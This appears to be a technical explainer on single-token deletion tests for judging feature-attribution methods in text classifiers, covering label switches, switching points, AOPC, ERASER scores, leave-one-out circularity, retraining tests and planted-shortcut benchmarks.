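# Single-token deletion as a test of feature importance in text classifiers: what label switches show and what they miss

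## What is a token deletion test, and what does a label switch record?

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A token deletion test removes one token, a small unit of text, and runs the classifier on what remains to see whether the label changes. This change is called a label switch, or a flip in many papers. Researchers use the test to find out which words a classifier depends on and to check other tools built for the same purpose. The procedure is also called single-token deletion, leave-one-out or occlusion.

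### From text to label

Before a classifier can process a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a language model that many classifiers are built on, has a vocabulary of 30,522 entries. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rarer strings into pieces. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of SUPPORTS, which a Llama model's tokenizer splits into S, UPPORT and S. Deleting only the middle token leaves two stray letters, so an experimenter who wants to test words must delete all the pieces of a word together.

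From the token sequence the classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose a review gets the logits 2, 1 and −1 for positive, neutral and negative. The probabilities are then about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit gets the label.

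A two-class model may have a single logit $z$, which the sigmoid function converts into the probability of the positive class:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. The classifier outputs "positive" when the probability is above the decision threshold. This threshold is usually 0.5, so the sign of the logit gives the label, but other values can be chosen. For a model that gives a yes or no on each of several labels, *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a search over nine thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, scored on 200 validation examples. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes the positive label from a text with a logit of 2, even though neither the text nor the model has changed.

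The logit margin is the gap between the winning class's logit and the runner-up's:

$$m(x) = z_{\hat{y}} - \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} z_j$$

Here $x$ is the text and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. In the three-class review, the margin is 1, so "positive" is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable as "neutral". If a classifier has a single logit and a threshold of zero, the margin is the logit's absolute value.

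### Explanation methods and faithfulness

We can't tell from these numbers which tokens produced the label. An explanation method gives each token an attribution score, a number for its importance to one prediction. Importance here loosely means how much the prediction moves "if you change or remove the token", in the words of Marasović's lecture slides, *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) masks random sets of tokens, about half the text at a time, and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Shapley-value methods average a token's contribution over many subsets of the other tokens.

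These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The usual standard for deciding which explanation to trust is faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behavior for a particular input. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. For example, a reader will readily accept that "excellent" made a review positive, even if the classifier relied on something else. This matters legally in the United States, where a creditor who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and a plausible list that misdescribes the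 model does not meet the requirement.

Deletion is an attractive check because anyone who can run the classifier can use it, without access to the model's internals.

### The procedure and its two measurements

For a text of $n$ tokens the experimenter proceeds as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the full text and record the label and the logits.
2. Delete token $i$ and close the gap, leaving the other tokens in their order.
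3. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record the new label and logits.
4. Put the token back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every token has had its turn.

This takes $n + 1$ runs, one for the original text and one for each deletion. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) used movie-review sentences of about 20 tokens, which need about 21 runs each, and reading-comprehension passages of about 299 tokens, which need about 300. Because of step 4, each comparison is with the full text. In cumulative deletion, the experimenter instead leaves each token out and removes the next. Some experimenters replace the token with a mask or another word, which can also affect the result.

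Two quantities come out of the record. Write $x_{-i}$ for the text without token $i$. The deletion effect is the original score minus the score after deletion:

$$d_i = s(x) - s(x_{-i})$$

The score $s$ is the logit of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. Shanklin and colleagues specify that this class stays fixed when the classifier runs on other inputs, even if another class then has the highest logit. If the classifier outputs a single logit $z$, then $s$ is $z$ for a text originally classified as positive and $-z$ for one originally classified as negative. A token's deletion effect is positive if its presence raised $s$ and negative if its presence lowered $s$.

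The switch indicator is simpler:

$$F_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x_{-i}) \neq \hat{y}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take an invented example: a two-class model gives the text "slow but charming" a logit of 0.8, and so a positive label.

| Deleted token | Logit after deletion | Deletion effect | New label | Switch indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 2.1 | −1.3 | positive | 0 |
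| but | 0.5 | 0.3 | positive | 0 |
| charming | −0.9 | 1.7 | negative | 1 |

The indicator picks out "charming", which seems right. It is zero for both "slow" and "but", although deleting "slow" moved the logit more than four times as far as deleting "but", and in the opposite direction. A label switch records that the score crossed a boundary, and whether a given deletion effect is enough to cause a switch depends on the logit margin of the original text.

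With three or more classes, deleting a token can switch the label without lowering the logit of the originally predicted class. Suppose the top two logits are 2.0 and 1.0 before a deletion, and 2.1 and 2.5 after it. The label switches because the runner-up's logit rises by 1.5, but the deletion effect is −0.1 because the original winner's logit rises only slightly. Someone who looked only at the original winner's score would conclude that the token hardly mattered. Recording all the logits, as in steps 1 and 3, avoids this mistake.

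The measured effect of a deletion also depends on the units. Pham and colleagues first define the leave-one-out score as a difference in the classifier's confidence, a probability, but run their experiments in log-odds, $\log_2(p/(1-p))$. For a two-class model with a single logit, the log-odds equal the logit apart from the base of the logarithm. A deletion that lowers the logit by 1 lowers the probability by about 0.01 if the logit falls from 5 to 4, but by about 0.24 if it falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

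Researchers often summarize the indicators as a switch rate, which can mean either the share of deletions that switch the label or the share of texts with at least one such deletion. For example, deleting each token in turn from 100 texts of 20 tokens each gives 2,000 deletions. If 40 of those deletions switch the label, and they occur in 25 of the texts, the switch rate is 2% of deletions or 25% of texts.

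### In what sense the test is counterfactual

Papers often call the shortened text a counterfactual, which can be misread as a claim about the world. The deletion test shows only what this model would output for another input. If a classifier reads hospital notes and recommends admission or discharge, deleting "headache" from a note shows how the classifier treats the note without that word, but not whether the patient would have needed a bed without the headache or what else the doctor would then have written. Sarpong and Commey count confusing attribution with causal effects in the world among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains.

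Pham and colleagues raise a further objection, in terms they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. They treat the presence of the token as a treatment, and define the token's true effect as

$$\text{ITE} = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(T = 0)]$$

where ITE stands for individual treatment effect, $f$ is the classifier's confidence, and $do(T = 0)$ means that somebody realistically removes the token. The second term is an average over the many plausible texts that could stand in the original's place. Single-token deletion supplies one text, often an ungrammatical one, and Pham and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a biased estimate of the ITE. How much this hurts depends on what the experimenter wants to know. As an estimate of what the word contributes across natural texts, one mutilated sentence is thin evidence. As a statement about this classifier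 and these two strings, the result is exact: the classifier is the same, the inputs differ by one token, and so the edit caused whatever difference appears in the output.

*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in yet another sense. In its prompts, a counterfactual is a customer review that differs from the original by as few edits as possible and gets a different label. The experimenter searches for an edit that changes the label, whereas in a deletion test the experimenter deletes a chosen token and checks whether the label changes, which it usually doesn't.

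### Two origins

Explaining a prediction by removing part of the input is an older idea than today's language models. In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko compared a classifier's prediction for a case with its prediction when the value of one attribute is unknown. An attribute in a table, such as a patient's age, cannot be deleted like a word, so they approximated its absence by averaging the predictions over its possible values. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered coalitions, or subsets, of attributes, an approach that leads to Shapley-value methods. The number of coalitions doubles with every attribute, so they used sampling. A 20-token text has more than a million subsets, while a deletion test on it takes 21 runs.

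Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the approach to neural networks for language. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units inside the network, and whole words. Their importance score for a word is

$$I = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e) - S(e, \neg w)}{S(e)}$$

where $S(e)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label of text $e$, $S(e, \neg w)$ is the same quantity after the erasure of word $w$, and $E$ is the set of test texts that contain the word. As printed, the formula gives a negative number when erasure hurts the model, whereas their tables show such words with positive scores, so a reader has to reverse the sign.

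Li and colleagues applied the score to three sentiment models: a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and two versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the LSTM that reads in both directions, 32 in the one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network. They took such gaps as a sign that the gates help a model focus on sentiment words. But the size of the scores can mislead, because the formula divides by $S(e)$, which is close to zero when the model is confident. If deleting a word lowers the correct label's probability to 0.35, the score is about 103 when the probability started at 0.99 and less than 4 when it started at 0.80.

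Some words had scores of the opposite sign, which meant that the model did better without them. One was "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. This result is possible only because the score is based on the correct label, which human annotators supplied. The deletion effect is based on the predicted label, whether right or wrong, so it describes the model's behavior rather than its accuracy.

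The label switch itself appears in the second half of the paper. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal changes the predicted label:

$$\min |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x_{-D}) \neq \hat{y}(x)$$

Trying every combination of words is impractical for hotel reviews that averaged 120 words, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning. It received a reward for each label switch, and the reward was smaller when more words were deleted. A label switch after a single-token deletion is the special case in which deleting one token is enough.

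### The models that researchers test now

Two kinds of classifier have since replaced recurrent networks. One is the fine-tuned model, which a developer makes by adding a classification layer to a general language model, such as BERT, and training the whole on labeled examples. Pham and colleagues tested BERT classifiers of this type. Fine-tuned models remain competitive. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two fine-tuned successors of BERT, scored 81.7 and 80.0 on macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy, while a newer method that needs no fine-tuning scored 76.7.

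The other kind is a generative language model that receives the text in a prompt and answers with a label. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use this setup to evaluate explanation methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The score is the logit of the next token, such as "Negative", and the experimenter compares only the label words. Small details of tokenization can spoil the comparison. For the two models in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, "yes" is one token with a space in front and two tokens without it. When a label spans several tokens, as SUPPORTS does, the experimenter has to add their log-probabilities.

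*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) extends the idea beyond classification. It compares Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to grade-school math problems with and without one seemingly inert word suppressed. The final answer changed in 23.0% of the problems where such a word was found, more often from wrong to right (13.5%) than from right to wrong (4.6%).

The $n + 1$ runs take a lot of compute when the prompt is long. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the score after every possible single deletion. The number of model evaluations it needs depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the prompt. Its guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that interactions among suppressed tokens fade quickly as they become more complex. The paper's experiments on the small model Llama-3.2-1B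 were consistent with this assumption. The algorithm estimates scores rather than labels, so when an estimate is within its margin of error of the decision boundary, only an exact run can show whether the label switched.

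## How is deletion used to validate an explanation method?

An explanation method ranks the tokens of a text by attribution score, and deletion tests whether that ranking reflects how much the classifier relies on each token. If the classifier relies on the tokens that a method ranks first, deleting them should switch the label more often than deleting low-ranked or randomly chosen tokens. Because one text is weak evidence, researchers repeat the comparison over hundreds or thousands of texts and prefer the method whose top-ranked tokens cause the most switches.

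This inference assumes that deleting a token only removes its influence, and that a single token can matter enough to noticeably affect the result. If either assumption is false, a method can score badly even though its ranking is right. Researchers therefore rarely treat the scores as absolute grades. They compare several methods on the same classifier and texts, and nearly always include a random ranking.

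### One deletion against a control

Write $t(x)$ for the token with the highest attribution score in text $x$. Over $N$ texts, the share whose label switches when that token goes is

$$R_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} F_{t(x)}(x)$$

where $F$ is the switch indicator. The control is the share that switches after the deletion of a random token. An experimenter who has already deleted every token in turn can calculate it without drawing anything at random, as the average of all the indicators in each text:

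$$R_{\text{rand}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{i=1}^{n_x} F_i(x)$$

In the earlier example of 100 texts, deleting a random token switches the label of 2% of texts on average. Only 25 texts have a token whose deletion switches the label, so no ranking can do better than 25%. If deleting each text's top-ranked token switches 10 labels, the method does five times better than random deletion but finds a switching token in only 10 of the 25 texts that have one.

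*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) applies this kind of check to attention. An attention layer computes a weighted average of the internal representations of words or sentences, with weights that add up to one. People often read a high weight as a sign of importance. Serrano and Smith set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and reran the final classification layer, without deleting any tokens. The layers before the attention layer still processed the full text, so the test measures how much a representation matters inside the network rather than how much a word matters in the input.

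Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the main experiment, the last attention layer assigned weights to sentences. For each text, they removed the highest weight and, separately, a random one, and recorded whether each removal changed the label.

| Result | Share of texts, range over four datasets |
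|---|---|
| Neither removal switched the label | 84.2–89.6% |
| Only removing the highest weight did | 7.6–12.2% |
| Both did | 0.5–2.7% |
| Only removing the random weight did | roughly 1–3% |

Only the second and fourth rows help to compare the two removals. In those rows, removing the highest weight switches the label several times as often as removing the random one, so attention passes the test. But for more than four texts in five, the test doesn't show which removal matters more. This surprised Serrano and Smith, since most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence for a label is often spread over several sentences, any one of which would be enough.

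They also measured how much each removal changed the class probabilities overall, which can reveal an effect even when the label stays the same. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the probabilities more than removing the random weight. For many texts, though, the difference was close to zero even when the two weights were 0.4 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies the same check outside text classification, to neural networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Perturbing the stop with the highest attribution score changed the network's decision in about 47% to 52% of steps. The paper also repeats the test on untrained networks with random weights. With one architecture, the trained network switched only about 1.7 times as often as the random one, compared with about 3.5 times or more for the others, so some of that architecture's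 score came from its design rather than its training. Three explanation methods scored within 0.02 of each other but highlighted different kinds of features. A deletion score can therefore expose a poor ranking, but methods with the same score may still give users different explanations.

### Deleting down the ranking

Since a single deletion leaves most labels unchanged, researchers often turn to cumulative deletion and work down the ranking from the top. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, scored rankings by the switching point, the share of a text's words that have to go before the label changes for the first time:

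$$\text{SP}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \min \{ k : \hat{y}(x_{-(1..k)}) \neq \hat{y}(x) \}$$

Here $x_{-(1..k)}$ is the text without its $k$ top-ranked words. A lower switching point is better, because a good ranking puts the decisive words first. The score needs only predicted labels, so it works for classifiers that don't return probabilities.

Nguyen trained logistic regression and a small neural network on each of two tasks. The tasks were to classify movie reviews as positive or negative and to classify newsgroup posts as coming from a Christianity group or an atheism group. She compared a random ranking, LIME with different numbers of masked samples, word omission (single-token deletion) and gradient-based saliency. The table gives the average percentage of words deleted before the first label switch.

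| Ranking | Reviews, logistic regression | Reviews, neural network | Newsgroups, logistic regression | Newsgroups, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 17.5 | 19.7 | 43.9 | 53.3 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 4.7 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 25.9 |
| Word omission | 4.5 | 6.4 | 16.0 | 26.6 |
| Saliency | – | 6.4 | – | 22.3 |

Every method beats random deletion by a wide margin, but the results also depend on the task. A method that has to delete 6% of the words to switch the label of a review has to delete 22% or more for a newsgroup post. According to Nguyen, this is because a few words such as "terrific" can settle the sentiment of a review, whereas the evidence for a topic is spread over more words. A switching point of 20% is therefore poor for reviews but good for newsgroup posts.

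Two of Nguyen's results suggest that deletion scores track the quality of a ranking. LIME's scores improve steadily with more samples, as expected, since more samples give it a better picture of the classifier. And when Nguyen deliberately spoiled the saliency rankings for reviews, replacing two, four, six and then eight of the top ten words with random ones, a related deletion score fell at each step, from 0.263 to 0.204, 0.149, 0.085 and 0.041. But these replacements are large errors, and deletion scores often can't show which of two competent methods is better. On reviews, the neural network's switching points for omission and saliency did not differ significantly.

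*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) instead treats the deleted words as the explanation ("without these words the label would have been different"), so the switching point is the number of words in the explanation. The paper caps this number at 30 and compares it with the result of deleting words at random. It also notes that a classifier has a default label, which it outputs when no features are left. Deleting everything therefore switches any other label, but a text that already has the default label may never switch.

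Serrano and Smith had the same problem when they extended their experiment to cumulative removal, and they excluded the texts whose label never changed. On the remaining texts, they removed attention weights in order until the label switched. The ideal benchmark would be the smallest set of weights whose removal switches the label, but there are too many sets to try, so they compared rankings with one another instead. If another ranking regularly switches the label with fewer removals, attention is not putting the most important items first. Attention had looked fairly good against a random weight, but it looked much worse against a ranking by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that processed words in context before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the texts.

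The switching point stops at the first switch. A switch curve continues and records, after each number of deletions $k$, the share of texts whose label differs from the original:

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[ \hat{y}(x_{-(1..k)}) \neq \hat{y}(x) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The usual summary is the area under this curve, and a larger area is better. This score and the average switching point carry different information because labels can switch back. If they never did, the area (plotted against the fraction of tokens deleted) would equal one minus the average switching point, apart from rounding. Here is an invented ten-token review that starts with a 0.90 probability of being positive.

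| Tokens deleted | Probability of "positive" | Label | Lost probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | positive | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | positive | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | negative | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.55 | positive | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.30 | negative | 0.60 |

The switching point is 2 out of 10, or 0.2, regardless of later label changes. The switch curve counts this review as switched at steps 2 and 4, but not at step 3.

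### Scoring lost confidence

The last column of the table suggests another kind of score, based on how much probability the predicted class loses. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Nguyen used alongside the switching point, averages that loss over the first $K$ deletions:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ p(x) - p(x_{-(1..k)}) \right]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class originally predicted. The divisor is $K+1$ because the undeleted text counts as a step with zero loss. For the invented review and $K = 4$, the AOPC is $1.60 / 5 = 0.32$. Unlike a switch, this average registers the drop from 0.90 to 0.70. It can also test the bottom of a ranking: if a method marks certain words as evidence against the predicted label, deleting them should raise the probability and make the AOPC negative. In Nguyen's experiments it did, though these values were small,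 about −0.07 for reviews compared with 0.24 for supporting words in the neural network.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made lost confidence the standard measure in language research. ERASER is a benchmark, a shared collection of datasets and scores, for models that give a rationale, meaning a set of tokens offered as the reason for a prediction. For models that give attribution scores instead, the rationale $R$ consists of the top-ranked tokens. The benchmark has two scores for faithfulness:

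$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{-R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

For comprehensiveness, $x_{-R}$ is the text without the rationale. A large drop is good because it suggests that the rationale contained information the prediction depended on. For sufficiency, $x_R$ is the rationale alone, and a small drop is good because the rationale is then enough to support the prediction. A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive label, then "excellent" alone is sufficient but not comprehensive.

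Both scores depend on the length of the rationale. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) objects that a suitable length is hard to choose without human rationales to measure, and that scores from datasets with different rationale lengths are not comparable. DeYoung and colleagues also provide versions that average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They argue that these versions require less computation than deleting every token separately or counting how many tokens must be deleted before the label changes. In a 20-token sentence, 5% is one token, so comprehensiveness at 5% equals the deletion effect of the top-ranked token, measured in probability.

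*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia et al., 2023) reports comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference, an ERASER dataset about the results of clinical trials. Deleting the rationale lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.13 when tokens were selected by attention, 0.15 by gradients and 0.16 by LIME, compared with 0.05 for random tokens. The differences among the three methods are much smaller than the difference between any of them and random selection.

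ERASER also contains rationales marked by people. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that human rationales do not necessarily score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and noted that this makes them an odd gold standard for machine rationales. Human rationales may score poorly because annotators mark what would convince a person, while the deletion scores depend on what influenced a particular model.

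Nguyen tested whether deletion scores track how well an explanation helps people predict a classifier's output. She showed crowd workers texts with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess the classifier's output, whether or not it was right. On reviews, they guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlights, 85% with saliency and 87% with word omission. The correlation between deletion scores and the workers' success on individual texts was only moderate, 0.37 at best. On one newsgroup post, the two measures disagreed. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary" and "proofs", and deleting them quickly switched the label, so the explanation scored well. The classifier had predicted Christianity, and all of these words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. But the post plainly came from the atheism newsgroup, and the workers guessed atheism. Both the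 good deletion score and the poor human score were correct, because the explanation identified what the classifier used, even though it made little sense to people.

### How researchers score generative models in 2026

The classifiers in these studies are now old, but researchers still use cumulative deletion on generative language models. Huang and Chan mainly propose a different test, which masks tokens at random in proportion to their scores, but they also report a classical deletion experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They remove tokens in order of attribution score, 5% at a time for 20 steps, and measure the area under a curve of "flip probability", the probability that the label has switched. The tasks are classifying sentiment in IMDb reviews and single sentences (SST2), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

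| Ranking (Llama) | IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.231 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.246 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.245 |
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.276 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.286 |

Higher scores are better. The two gradient methods do slightly worse than random deletion on both sentiment tasks, but better than attention on BoolQ. Averaging over tasks hides this reversal. The sentiment results also differ from Nguyen's results with small networks, where a gradient ranking needed about a tenth as many deletions as a random one on reviews. So a method's success on one kind of classifier is weak evidence that it can be trusted on another.

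None of the areas comes close to 1, probably partly because of the default label. If a model gives every text the same label once all its tokens are deleted, then in a balanced two-class task about half the texts end up with the label they started with, and the switch curve finishes near 0.5.

Huang and Chan say they score label switches rather than changes in probability to make the comparison more robust. Other studies use probability. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies a model that detects dementia from language, masks the top-ranked tokens and records how much the probability of dementia falls, then restores them and records how much it rises. The way a token is removed also matters. *ICE* (2026) reports cases in which rankings pass the test when tokens are deleted but score below chance when the tokens are replaced with other text.

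### When the explanation and the test are the same measurement

Single-token deletion is itself an explanation method, called leave-one-out, since the deletion effects can serve as attribution scores. If researchers score each method by the average deletion effect of its top-ranked token, no other method can beat leave-one-out, because it ranks the token with the largest deletion effect first in every text.

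Scoring by label switches does not help. With a single logit and a threshold of zero, a deletion switches the label if its effect is larger than the logit margin. If deleting any one token switches the label, deleting the token with the largest effect does too. In the example with 100 texts, leave-one-out would therefore switch all 25 texts that a single deletion can switch. With three or more classes, the deletion effect may miss a switch caused by a rise in the runner-up's logit, but ranking tokens by the logit margin that remains after deletion avoids this.

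Leave-one-out would get this perfect score on any classifier, even one with random weights, so the score is not evidence that leave-one-out is a good explanation method. The comparison is also unfair to other methods, because they can at best tie.

Cumulative deletion is a more demanding test, because the effects of deleting words one at a time do not determine the effect of deleting several together. Nguyen treats word omission (leave-one-out) as optimal for logistic regression, where each word contributes to the score separately and omission recovers those contributions. She warns that it may not be optimal for neural networks, because it estimates each word's contribution independently. Her results on newsgroup posts support this warning. The neural network's label switched after 22.3% of the words were deleted in the order given by saliency, compared with 26.6% for omission. Because omission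 can do worse than other methods on this test, a good result is some evidence in its favor, though it still has the advantage of removing words in the same way as the test.

This issue arises in Huang and Chan's evaluation of Value Zeroing, which sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures how much the output changes. They note that if the test scored changes in probability, Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound, because it measures those changes directly. They suggest that scoring label switches may weaken this advantage, because the score then depends on whether the prediction crosses a class boundary, not how far it moves. Value Zeroing still had the highest average on Llama and came second on Mistral, with 0.283 to attention's 0.302. The deletion score alone can't show whether it won on Llama because it is the most faithful method or because it resembles the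 test.

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah asked why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation, one should use LIME or gradients instead of searching directly for the ranking with the best score. They used beam search, which builds a ranking step by step and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step, and it performed strongly. They describe a duality between definition and evaluation, in which any score that can judge explanations can also define a good one.

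One response is to accept the definition. Someone who wants to know which single deletion would most reduce the score can run the deletions, and the answer needs no validation. If a method approximates these effects with fewer runs, as Liaw and colleagues' sketching algorithm does, only the accuracy of the approximation needs checking. The other response is to discount the score because the method optimized it, and to judge the method on something it did not optimize. This is better for anyone who claims that a ranking does more than predict the effects of deletions, for instance that it shows what the classifier learned.

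### Raising the score without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues raised the scores by changing the classifier while leaving the explanations as they were. They added a detector that identifies whether an input is a complete text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale missing. The model gives its usual prediction for complete texts, but when the rationale is missing, it gives an output that makes the loss of confidence look large. Users submit only complete texts, so they would notice no difference.

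On Evidence Inference, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 with LIME's rationales and from 0.05 to 0.65 with random ones. The model's accuracy, measured by F1, stayed at 58.2 in both cases. So a random explanation of the altered model scored about four times as high as a LIME explanation of the original model. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

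This attack matters little to a researcher who compares several explanation methods on one ordinary classifier, because nobody has tampered with the classifier and any quirk in how it handles incomplete texts affects all the methods. It matters more when a company supplies both the classifier and its explanations, and an auditor or a customer relies on the scores. The attack also means that higher scores don't show that one classifier is easier to explain than another. Even models that nobody has tampered with respond differently to the same edit. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that the median agreement between models on the effects of deleting single words was only 0.168, compared with 0.451 for whole sentences.

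### Tests with a known answer, and retraining

The circularity would disappear if researchers knew in advance which tokens the classifier relies on. Logistic regression comes close to allowing this because its weights show what each word contributes, which is why Nguyen used it. But the result may not carry over to neural networks, whose internal workings people want explained.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues tested explanation methods on neural networks for which they knew the important tokens in advance. They planted a shortcut in the training data, such as an added token that always goes with one label. A classifier trained on such data learns to use the shortcut, which the researchers can confirm by adding it to new texts and checking that the prediction follows. They then checked whether each explanation method ranked the planted tokens highest.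 They also planted shortcuts that depend on context or on the order of two tokens. Some popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a simple gradient method that others had dismissed did remarkably well on BERT.

Such a test can also validate leave-one-out, since the right answer comes from how the experimenters built the data and not from a deletion. But a planted shortcut is rare in ordinary text and predicts the label almost perfectly, so a method that finds it may still do poorly on a classifier that combines weak evidence from thirty words. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that can't find a token on which the label entirely depends is unlikely to do better with subtler evidence.

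After a deletion, the classifier receives a text unlike those it was trained on, so a change in its output may reflect the unusual input as well as the missing information. To address this problem, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They remove the features that a method ranks highest from all the training and test examples, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, a drop in accuracy means that the removed features carried information. In their experiments with images, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking of features.

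DeYoung and colleagues compare their averaged scores to ROAR, but note that ERASER reuses the existing model at every rationale length, whereas ROAR trains a new one each time. Reusing the model takes less computation. It also avoids a problem with retraining, which is that ROAR can give a faithful explanation a low score. Suppose that every positive review in a dataset contains both the word "great" and a rating such as "8/10", and that a classifier has learned to use only "great". A faithful method ranks "great" first. ROAR deletes it everywhere, the new classifier learns to use the ratings instead, and accuracy hardly changes. This makes "great" look unimportant, even though the original classifier depended on it. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features carry information about the labels in a dataset than to explaining why a given model made a given prediction.

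Another option is to train the model on such edits before the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. The attribution scores must predict the effects of the edits to within a set tolerance, and the model must have seen edits of that kind in training. If the experimenter replaces tokens with a mask, for example, the training texts must have included masks. The original model is still the one being tested, but only people who control the training can use this option. A classifier trained on ordinary complete texts does not meet the training condition.

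### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the criteria used to test explanations need not agree about which explanation is better. They write eight published criteria in a common form that specifies which edited inputs the experimenter compares with the original, how each comparison counts for or against the explanation, and how the results combine into one number. The criteria fall into three groups.

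| What a faithful explanation should do | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Its attribution scores match or track the changes in the model's score | Explanation infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The model's score moves when someone disturbs the features it identifies | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| The model's score stays high with only these features, or barely moves when someone disturbs the rest | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, PGU |

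The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked features are perturbed, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures the same for the remaining features. Insertion AUC measures how quickly the score recovers as the top-ranked features are restored. Checking whether a deletion switches the label belongs in the second group, but it is coarser because it counts only changes large enough to cross the decision boundary.

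Infidelity measures the squared gap between the change that the attribution scores predict and the change that actually occurs. If the only edits are single deletions, it becomes

$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - d_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution score of token $i$ and $d_i$ its deletion effect. Leave-one-out gets a perfect zero, again by construction.

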